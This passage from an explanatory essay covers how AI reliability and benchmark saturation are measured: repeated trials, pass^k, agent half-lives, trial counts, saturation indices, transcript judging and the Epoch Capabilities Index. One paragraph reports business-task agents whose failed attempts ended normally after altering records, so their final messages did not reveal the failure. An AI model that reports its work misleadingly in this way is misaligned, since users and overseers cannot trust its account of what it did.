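The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the steps were independent, these lengths would imply success rates of about 99.99, 99.95 and 99.81 percent per step. A test of single additions would need thousands of items to distinguish such rates, but on the long task GPT-5 managed 18 times as many additions as Gemini. Lengthening a task can therefore raise a test's ceiling even if every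 step stays easy. These were the leading models of 2025, and newer ones may handle much longer tasks.

A system can also be far more reliable than the model inside it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Their system asked a model for one move at a time and sampled answers until one led every other by k votes. It discarded answers with warning signs such as faulty formatting, because these often accompany bad reasoning. Using relatively small models, the system completed more than a million steps without an error.

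If a model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the vote picks the right answer is

1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k).

For a model that is right 99 percent of the time, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate per move to about one in a million. The chance of finishing all the moves without an error is about 34 percent. A lead of four votes raises that chance to 99 percent.

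As with pooled human answers, voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the votes share. Someone also has to divide the task into small steps first, which is easy for this puzzle but much harder for most office work.

### At least one success, or no failures

Researchers who repeat each task several times commonly report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on code generation and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents.

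Suppose one agent has an 80 percent chance of success on every task, and another always succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both average 80 percent. With four attempts per task, the first agent has a pass@4 of 99.8 percent and a pass^4 of 41 percent, while the second scores 80 percent on both.

Testers usually make more than k attempts and use them to estimate the result for k. Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives a biased estimate. If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, for example, 0.9¹⁰ suggests a pass^10 of 35 percent. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of ten attempts that contain neither of the two failures, which is 24 percent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for pass@k as 1 minus the share of groups of k attempts that contain no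 success.

Real agents usually fall between these two extremes. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61 percent of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, and it succeeded on all eight attempts at a task 25 percent of the time. If the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally difficult, the second figure would have been 2 percent.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with newer models. Its benchmark has 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's records in the right state. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

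| Model | Single attempts | All 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If every attempt were independent and every task equally hard, all three figures in the last column would be below 0.1 percent. Failures are therefore heavily concentrated in certain tasks. The concentration differs between models, so a 9-point gap between Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 on single attempts becomes a 30-point gap when all 20 attempts must succeed.

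Similarly, the research organization METR, which compares AI agents with human experts on software tasks, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines METR's results for 26 AI systems and finds that all of a system's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases. A model that treats attempts as independent and bases the chance of success on how long a task takes humans predicted about 60 percent.

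Concentrated failures are easier to manage than random ones if users can learn which tasks to avoid, but a few repeated trials may not be enough to identify those tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 every time. Its scores varied between attempts on 25 percent of the 87 tasks, and on 46 percent in a separate round that used 50 of the same tasks and the same settings.

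### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, applies repeated trials to questions that most people find easy. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. Another is to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with four closely related versions of a task.

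The top five of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on single attempts and scored 100 percent on the family measure that allows four tries. On the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers every version correctly every time, which means 16 correct answers in a row. The top five averaged 85.8 percent on this measure, with scores ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 percent.

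A model that succeeded on each prompt independently with 97 percent probability would get credit for only 61 percent of families. If all its failures fell in the same few families, it could get credit for up to 97 percent. The actual average is between the two, so the failures cluster but still affect many more families than the single-attempt score suggests.

Whether the exam looks saturated depends on the measure. Among 12 representative models, scores ranged from 98.5 to 100 percent with four tries and from 18.6 to 92.4 percent on the strictest measure. The weaker models nearly always got an answer right within four tries, so most of their failures were lapses rather than a complete lack of ability. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

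The researchers selected prompts in a way that makes the failure rates look higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions. They built each family from a seed prompt, which they kept only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. The failure also had to be surprising, like the examples people share on social media. A score of 97 percent therefore doesn't mean that the best models fail 3 percent of all simple questions. The selection also puts those five models at a disadvantage compared with newer ones, because their failures helped determine which prompts were kept.

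With 136 families, a score of 85.8 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between the leading models are uncertain. It is also unclear how people would do on the strictest measure. The benchmark defines a task as elementary if a majority of humans can complete it, but someone answering 16 questions about coffee mugs might well miscount once.

### Whether reliability has improved

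Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that capability has grown faster than reliability over the past two years. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research tasks that require web browsing and work with files. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and simulated technical faults. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Most models coped well with technical faults, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

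Part of this result depends on how the researchers define consistency. For a task with success rate p, their score is (2p−1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. This definition is meant to separate consistency from ability. But an agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time falls from 1 to 0, although most users would prefer the improved agent. An agent that goes from 90 to 99 percent rises from 0.64 to 0.96. Consistency can therefore grow slowly while pass^k grows substantially, especially when many tasks are going from never solved to sometimes solved.

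Rabanser and colleagues also point out that the reliability people need depends on who checks the work. A coding assistant that is right 90 percent of the time can help a programmer who reviews every suggestion, but the same success rate would be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds without supervision.

### The half-life of an AI agent

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially with the length of the task, measured as the time a human would need. The agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one workday would have a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

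The model predicts how much shorter a task has to be for higher reliability. For an agent with a half-life of ten hours:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

METR found that the length of tasks agents could complete with 50 percent reliability was doubling every seven months. At that pace, each additional nine of reliability on a given task, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, would take about two more years. Faster progress would shorten that time proportionally.

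The exponential curve fitted METR's data for AI agents roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. It fitted the human data poorly. Humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts a success rate of 0.4 percent at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, but also that the human results might simply combine people of different abilities. The model may also suit some kinds of work better than others. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies it to mathematical programming puzzles, notes that these often depend on one correct insight rather than a long derivation without errors.

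In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and accepted a reanalysis that used a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), where t is the length of the task and s sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the risk of failure per minute (the hazard) is constant, and if κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates of κ were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

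A lower κ raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks and lowers it on very short ones. With κ at 0.6, an agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks would succeed on 20 percent of 40-hour tasks, instead of 6 percent under a constant hazard. But it would reach 99 percent success only on tasks of up to about 31 seconds, instead of 8.7 minutes. Ord adds that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99 percent length about 20 times higher. He concludes that the lengths at which agents reach 99 percent are "deeply uncertain".

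A hazard curve can decline even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose an agent's half-life is eight hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the agent will succeed on 71 percent of one-hour tasks and 25 percent of eight-hour tasks. With a single constant hazard, 71 percent success at one hour would imply only 6 percent at eight hours. The risk seems to fall over time because the longer successes are mostly on easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

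Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the kind fitted to METR's data can never rule out a hazard that rises within tasks. Repeated runs provide additional evidence, because if the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. This holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length.

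In METR's data, succeeding twice at a task was typically easier than succeeding once at a task twice as long. For the median frontier model, it was about as likely as succeeding once at a task 1.3 times as long in the older data release and 1.4 times as long in the newer one. This suggests a hazard that rises during a task, as it would if errors compounded. The same pattern would appear if tasks became harder for AI faster than they became longer for humans. The evidence for a rising hazard is strongest for the five frontier models in the older release. In the newer one, when Zhao used only tasks that humans had been timed on, none of the ten frontier models showed clear evidence of a rising hazard. No model in the main analyses showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. To settle the question, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths.

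### How many clean trials a nine requires

It takes many trials to show that a system is highly reliable, even if it never fails. After n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it follows from the chance of n successes in a row, which is (1−q)ⁿ if the true failure rate is q. That chance is 5 percent when q is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3.

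| Success rate to show | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 300 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 |

One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so showing 99.9 percent reliability requires about 4,700 trials. A system also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. A system that succeeds 99.95 percent of the time has half the permitted failure rate, but only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At 99.99 percent, its chance is 74 percent.

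Repeating the same task is a poor substitute for testing new ones. If a tester runs 300 tasks ten times each, and each task has the same outcome all ten times, the 3,000 trials contain only 300 independent results. A perfect score then supports a success rate of at least 99 percent, not 99.9 percent. An answer key that is wrong on one item in 1,000 would also add an average of three false failures across the 3,000 trials.

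METR gives similar reasons for not reporting the length of task that agents complete 99 percent of the time. Measuring it would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes reliable human completion times harder to get. A few broken tasks would also greatly affect the result.

When failures are rare, it takes a very large number of trials to show that a system is reliable. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

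A fleet that drives that far may well have some deaths even if it is safer than human drivers. If its true rate were 20 percent lower, it would take about 5 billion miles to distinguish the difference from chance at the same level of confidence. Over that distance, the fleet would have about 44 deaths where human drivers would have about 55. A fleet can have strong evidence about minor crashes long before it has much about deaths, because minor crashes are more common. For a type of crash that human drivers have once per million miles, 3 million miles without one are enough to show that the fleet's rate is lower. All these comparisons require similar roads and weather, and after a major software update it may be unclear how much the earlier miles still count.

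Trials alone are impractical for verifying the strictest standards. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Testing this directly would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Safety engineers therefore also model how a system could fail, as nuclear regulators do for thousands of possible reactor failures.

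### When one success is enough

Reliability gains above 99 percent matter very little when failures do little harm and a success is easy to recognize. A mathematician needs only one valid proof of a theorem, and a proof checker like Lean can reject the failed attempts. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one proof.

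If a system solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it needs an average of 1/p attempts to solve it once. Raising p from 1 to 2 percent cuts that average from 100 to 50, but raising p from 99 to 99.9 percent cuts it only from 1.010 to 1.001. When one success is enough, a system at 99 percent has almost nothing left to gain on that problem, and the number of harder problems it can solve at all would be a better measure of progress.

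Retries help less when the same tasks keep failing. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 89.35 percent of the business tasks that Li and colleagues used. If its attempts had been independent, each with its average chance of success, it would have solved practically all of them. The roughly 11 percent of tasks it never solved may need a better model rather than more attempts.

Those business tasks also show why a high pass@k can be misleading outside mathematics. A failed attempt to issue a refund may change the wrong customer's account, while a failed proof does no harm. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had changed records, so neither the agent's final message nor its tool calls reliably showed whether the task had succeeded. Without a dependable check, a user can't tell which of 20 attempts to keep.

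The same arithmetic applies to anyone who has to prevent every failure. If an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, a filter that blocks 99 percent of attacks will let at least one through 63 percent of the time. The attacker needs only one success, so each extra nine in the filter's block rate is very valuable to the defender.

Searching for rare successes also requires a very accurate checker. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 produces a correct proof, and the checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000. It will then accept about ten bad proofs for every correct one. If the solver succeeded ten times as often, about half the accepted proofs would still be bad. With the original solver, cutting the checker's error rate to one in a million would leave about one bad proof for every hundred correct ones.

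## Whether systems with equal top scores still differ

Repeated trials can separate systems that tie on a single attempt, but most leaderboards give one score per system. When the top scores are almost equal, the systems may be equally able, or the test may be too easy or too short to separate them. To find out which, researchers need other evidence, such as results on harder questions or, for people, their later achievements.

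### How close a tie has to be

In their survey of 60 language-model benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues compared the gap between first and fifth place with the gap that chance could produce. For a score s on a test of n items, they estimate the standard error as

SE = √(s(1−s)/√n).

They divide the gap between the first and fifth scores by its combined standard error, √(SE₁² + SE₅²), to get a ratio R. The saturation index is then

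S = e^(−R²).

The index is 1 if first and fifth place have the same score, and it falls toward 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, which means a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

On MATH-500, the top score was 99.2 percent and the fifth was 98.2. By this formula the standard error of the gap is 3.4 points, so the index is 0.92. But the formula divides by √n where the textbook formula divides by n, so it treats 500 problems as if there were only about 22. With the textbook formula, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which counts as low saturation. (A gap of 1.4 standard errors is still too small to be sure that the first model is better than the fifth.)

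The choice matters more for larger tests. With 10,000 items, scores of 90 and 87.5 percent are 5.6 textbook standard errors apart, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance, but the index is 0.73. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to keep a few enormous tests from dominating the results. When they switched to the textbook version, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18 percent stayed in the same category. The finding that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on how the index treats test size.

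A high index doesn't require high scores, because the formula doesn't include the distance from 100 percent. LiveBench, whose creators regularly update its questions, had an index of 0.99 when its leaders scored about 79 percent. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, since the leaders are tied but the task is far from solved. Errors in the answer key could also hold scores at such a level. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, first and fifth place were 11.4 points apart, giving an index of 0.22.

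The error formula suits scores that are averages over a fixed set of items, like accuracy. Akhtar and colleagues say that ratings by AI judges need their own estimate of uncertainty. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has since applied the index to seven writing benchmarks.

### Features that predict saturation

A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in the survey. Among benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9 percent were highly saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age still predicted saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analyzed all the features together. Developers have had longer to tune their models to an old test, but models have also had longer to master the skill it measures, so age alone can't show whether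 a tie reflects mastery.

Larger tests were less saturated, but part of this result comes from how the index is calculated. Increasing a test from 100 to 10,000 items reduces the index's standard error by a factor of about 3.2. An index of 0.90 would then fall to 0.35 even if the models' scores stayed the same.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, though the researchers had expected public benchmarks to saturate faster. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to rule out a sizable benefit. Benchmarks with open-ended questions saturated about as often as multiple-choice ones.

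### Judging correct answers

A score records only whether each answer was right. The transcript, the full record of a model's work on a task, also contains its reasoning and any tool use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested whether transcripts can distinguish models when their scores no longer do.

The researchers simulated saturation using past models, which they grouped by half-year. They treated an item as saturated if the three strongest models of one half-year had all solved it. An AI judge then compared pairs of correct solutions to these items, one from a newer model and one from an older model, and predicted which came from the more capable model. The judge was one of the three strongest models from the earlier half-year. Because every solution was correct, it could not rely on accuracy. To measure each newer model's ability, the researchers used an item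 response model on the remaining items, which at least one of those three models had failed.

To convert the judge's verdicts into abilities, they first had it compare older models of known ability, which showed how much its preferences shifted with the gap in ability. Suppose a gap of one unit raises the logit of the judge's preference by 0.5. If the judge prefers a new model's solutions to an old model's 75 percent of the time, the logit is 1.10, so the new model is about 2.2 units more able. The final estimate combines comparisons with several older models and pulls uncertain results toward those models' average.

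The main test covered four domains and 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 with publicly available weights. The table shows the average squared error of the predictions. The baseline uses only scores. Because every observed answer is correct, it can only assign each new model the average ability of the older ones.

| Domain | Baseline error | Pairwise judging error | Ratio | Ratio when every model solved every item |
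|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 1.18 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

Pairwise judging cut the squared error by a factor of 5.3 overall. In the original units of ability, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5. The other methods did much worse. Asking the judge to rate one solution at a time from 1 to 10 gave an error of 1.01, and a statistical model based on features like length and hedging words gave 0.86.

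The baseline is easy to beat because it does not account for newer models being better on average. In coding, for example, the late-2025 models were about 1.2 units more able on average than the models before them, which accounts for roughly 70 percent of the baseline's squared error. Even a forecast that included this average improvement would have had an error of about 0.6, because the new models also differed from one another. Pairwise judging had an error of 0.17 for the same models, so it measured differences between individual models as well as general progress.

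The last column of the table is the closest match to a real tie. In the main test, a newer model could still fail some of the "saturated" items, and the judge didn't see those attempts. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only items that every older and newer model had solved. Pairwise judging still roughly halved the baseline error overall and remained much better in coding and cybersecurity, but it had no detectable advantage in science. Science solutions tend to be short, while two agents may fix the same program in very different ways. The stricter rule also changed which items the researchers used to measure ability, so the last two columns are not perfectly comparable.

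These results are good evidence that models with tied scores can differ in ability, at least on long tasks, but they don't show how often this happens. The researchers deliberately chose models with a range of abilities, so they knew there would be differences to find. Five leading models with similar training might differ much less.

### What the judges noticed and missed

The researchers removed parts of the transcripts to find out what the judges relied on. Hiding the models' reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Companies often hide the reasoning of their best models, which makes the method less useful where people most need it. Even so, pairwise judging without the reasoning beat the baseline on all six closed models tested in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

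Judges can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. One physics question asked for the possible energies of a simple quantum system. The weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, recalled the standard result, while the stronger one, GLM-5.2, derived it. The judge preferred GLM-5.2 whichever solution it read first, and praised the rigor of the derivation. But GLM-5.2 had written that the squares of 1 and −1 add to 1, and the judge missed the mistake. Stronger models may be more likely to write out derivations, but a developer could also train a weak model to do it.

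The judges did worst on the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When these appeared in early 2025, the judges could compare them only with older models that answered more directly. In mathematics, the squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three other new models. The judges rated the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. On a typical item where the judges' estimate implied a 50 percent chance of success, such a model would actually have succeeded about 89 to 95 percent of the time. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar length of the solutions cannot fully explain the error.

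*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* also reports that pairwise judging failed to improve on the baseline in four of ten science and mathematics tests going back to early 2024. Old comparison models were a particular problem. For the science ability of early-2026 models, the error was 0.25 with comparison models from the previous half-year but 10.39 with models from 2023. Showing the judge more solutions did not reliably help, because a judge with a consistent bias repeats it on every item.

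A tester relying on this method would therefore have missed the largest jump in ability during the period studied. Harder questions would have revealed the jump directly, and the researchers needed them anyway to check whether the judges were right.

### Children at the top of school tests

Lubinski and colleagues drew on the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which used the SAT, a college entrance test for students of 17 or 18, as its above-level test. The children took it before they turned 13, and their scores spread out widely. At that age, a child needed 500 points out of 800 on the mathematics part to be in the top 1 in 200, and 700 to be in the top 1 in 10,000.

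*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reviews the outcomes of more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 percent of ability. Lubinski and Benbow divided the participants into quarters by SAT score and compared their achievements more than 25 years later. The top quarter were considerably more likely than the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, published research or secured a patent.

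An earlier analysis of the study's participants gives percentages for two of these outcomes.

| Outcome | Bottom quarter of the top 1 percent | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a patent | 4.8% | 13.2% |
| Income in the top 5 percent | 4.8% | 10.5% |

The odds of holding a patent were about three times as high in the top quarter as in the bottom quarter, a difference of 1.1 logits. Even the bottom quarter held patents at a far higher rate than the general population, where the figure is about 1 percent. An ordinary school test would have given many of these children similar scores, although their prospects differed measurably.

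This result depended on the age at which the participants were tested. Lubinski and Benbow point out that if they had taken the same tests at 17 or 18, essentially all of them would have reached the maximum score. The data would then not have shown the differences between them, and researchers might have concluded that ability stops mattering above a certain level.

Some of the hidden differences were in the kind of ability rather than the amount. The researchers also tested the spatial ability of 563 participants, 160 of whom had published research or secured a patent by age 48. For those 160, mathematics and verbal scores at age 13 explained 10.5 percent of the variation in the type of creative work they had done, and adding spatial scores raised this to 18 percent. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* says that people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, while their mix of abilities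 predicts the field. Two people with the same total score may therefore have different mixes of abilities, which a single ranking can't show.

### Doubts about the career evidence

The percentages also show that an early test score only weakly determines a career, since nearly 87 percent of the top quarter held no patent. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, cite evidence that people with below-average reasoning ability in childhood rarely have major creative achievements later, but that high ability doesn't guarantee them.

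Education might explain part of the difference. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* raises the possibility that gifted children do well because they receive better teaching, and that average children might do as well with the same lessons. This is mainly an objection to comparing gifted children with everyone else, but it could also apply within the top 1 percent if the highest scorers got into better programs. Lubinski and Benbow reply that the pattern remains after accounting for level of education and university quality. Credentials are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though other advantages might contribute, such as encouragement from teachers who knew the scores.

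A more direct challenge is that differences might stop mattering at some higher level. *What Happened to the Participants of the Math Olympiad 1971?*, which follows Hungary's winning team, suggests that at the very top, a person's exact level of performance may say little about a later career. A single team is too small a group to establish this. Wai and Brown reviewed the broader claim that extra ability stops helping creativity beyond some threshold. They found little support for it, since several of the studies in its favor were small and those that found a threshold put it in different places. (Wai has also worked on research from the precocious youth study, and Lubinski and Benbow direct it, so these reviews are not fully independent of the evidence they assess.)

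Results for the top 1 in 10,000 are mixed. In a group of 320 from the precocious youth study, 7.5 percent had tenure at a research-intensive university about three decades after the test. In a similar group of 259 from a talent search at Duke University, the figure was 4.3 percent. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a blog post by a statistician who took part in the study as a child, gives 4.1 percent for two broader groups of participants after four decades. By this measure, the first group did clearly better than the broader groups and the Duke group did about the same, but the comparison is rough because the groups' ages differed.

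Some of these children reached the limits of the SAT before they were 13. Nobody measured how their abilities differed beyond that point, so their careers can't show whether those differences mattered. Some skills can't keep improving, even though no threshold is visible in careers. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has a best possible result, while research has no known one.

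## Joining many tests into one open-ended scale

The SAT spread out the gifted twelve-year-olds whose scores on ordinary school tests had bunched together at the top. AI models improve so fast that one harder test isn't enough for long, so researchers join many tests of increasing difficulty into a single scale. Models that have taken two of the tests link them, just as intermediate opponents connected Ava's rating to Dina's.

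Epoch AI's published scores on three mathematics benchmarks illustrate the idea. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, the OTIS Mock AIME imitates a high-school competition, and FrontierMath is much harder than both. A dash means the dataset has no score.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 17% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
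| o1-mini (high) | – | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (high) | – | 91% | 27% |

GPT-4 scored near the maximum on GSM8K but solved very few of the competition problems. Two years later, GPT-5 solved most of those problems but still failed nearly three quarters of FrontierMath. Judged by GSM8K alone, progress would have appeared to stop in 2023.

### One curve for each benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns such a chain into numbers. Its formula, which Ho and colleagues introduced, is

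score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C−D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter curve from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item. Ho and colleagues used average scores because many developers don't publish results for individual questions.

A benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty has a shallow slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the current scale.

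| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at a capability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at a capability of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to its difficulty, but it also saturates sooner.

The scale's zero is arbitrary, as in the Rasch model. Its unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes leaves α(C−D) unchanged. In the first version of the index, Ho and colleagues therefore fixed both by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning test, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI now fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

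### Three models and two tests

Suppose model A takes only an easy test and scores 50 percent. Model C takes only a hard test and scores 73 percent. Model B takes both and scores 95 percent on the easy test and 27 percent on the hard one. Let the easy test have a difficulty of 0 and both tests have a slope of 1.

On the easy test, A's logit is 0 and B's is 2.94, so their capabilities are 0 and 2.94. B's logit on the hard test is −0.99, so that test's difficulty is 0.99 above B's capability, at about 3.94. C's logit on the hard test is 0.99, so its capability is 4.93. A and C have no test in common, but the scale now puts them 4.93 units apart, and C's predicted score on the easy test is 99.3 percent.

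The estimate of this gap depends heavily on B. If each test has 100 questions, the standard error of the gap is about 0.59, and B's two scores account for roughly three quarters of its variance. With ten models like B instead of one, the standard error would fall to 0.34.

The example also assumes that we know the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the same scores would put C 1 unit above B instead of 2. To estimate that slope, an analyst needs hard-test scores from at least two models whose capabilities are already clear from other tests.

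### The first fit and the latest values

Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with three scores or fewer. The fit didn't use release dates or training compute, but the estimated capabilities of the best models still rose in a roughly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95 percent range 0.45 to 0.67). That yearly gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65.

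Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, replaced this procedure with one that gives a range of plausible capabilities for each model. The prior treats all capabilities within a wide range as equally plausible, and benchmark scores are still the only data. Epoch AI reports the average of each model's range and a 90 percent interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale, so the uncertainty about them is included in the other models' intervals.

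Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record in November 2026 with a score of 174, five points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. The Bayesian version also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another, such as 72 percent that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and 99 percent that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

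Two models five points apart on the scale can get nearly the same score on an old benchmark. The formula predicts 99.3 percent on ARC-AGI for Astra and 99.8 percent for Fable 5.2. On WeirdML, which has a shallower slope, it predicts 87 and 91 percent. A new benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, with a difficulty halfway between the two models' abilities, would separate their scores by 26 percentage points.

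### Perfect scores in the index

According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page, the index has no maximum, like Elo ratings. But a perfect score on a benchmark still has an infinite logit. The Bayesian version models the noise in each score with a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0 or 100 percent. Epoch AI therefore changes scores of 100 percent to 99.9 percent and scores of 0 to 0.1 percent before fitting.

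Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on the value that replaces a perfect score. Suppose a benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope and a typical noise level, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for models that score around 50 percent. Under Epoch AI's formulas, if a perfect score on this benchmark were the only evidence about a model, the best-fitting capability would depend on the replacement value.

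| Value that replaces 100% | Capability above the benchmark's difficulty |
|---|---|
| 99% | 17 points |
| 99.9% | 21 points |
| 99.99% | 23 points |

These differences are as large as the gap between Astra and Fable 5.2, but they matter less in practice because the fit also uses a model's other scores. It gives more weight to scores near 50 percent because they are more precise. On the same benchmark, a score near 50 percent locates a model to within about 2 points (one standard deviation), while a score near 99 percent locates it only to within about 10.

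Epoch AI also includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent. This excludes models whose ability the available tests cannot estimate, but it gives the index a practical ceiling. A model that scored above 90 percent on all but three of its benchmarks would have no ECI until somebody tested it on harder ones.

### Measuring tasks in human time

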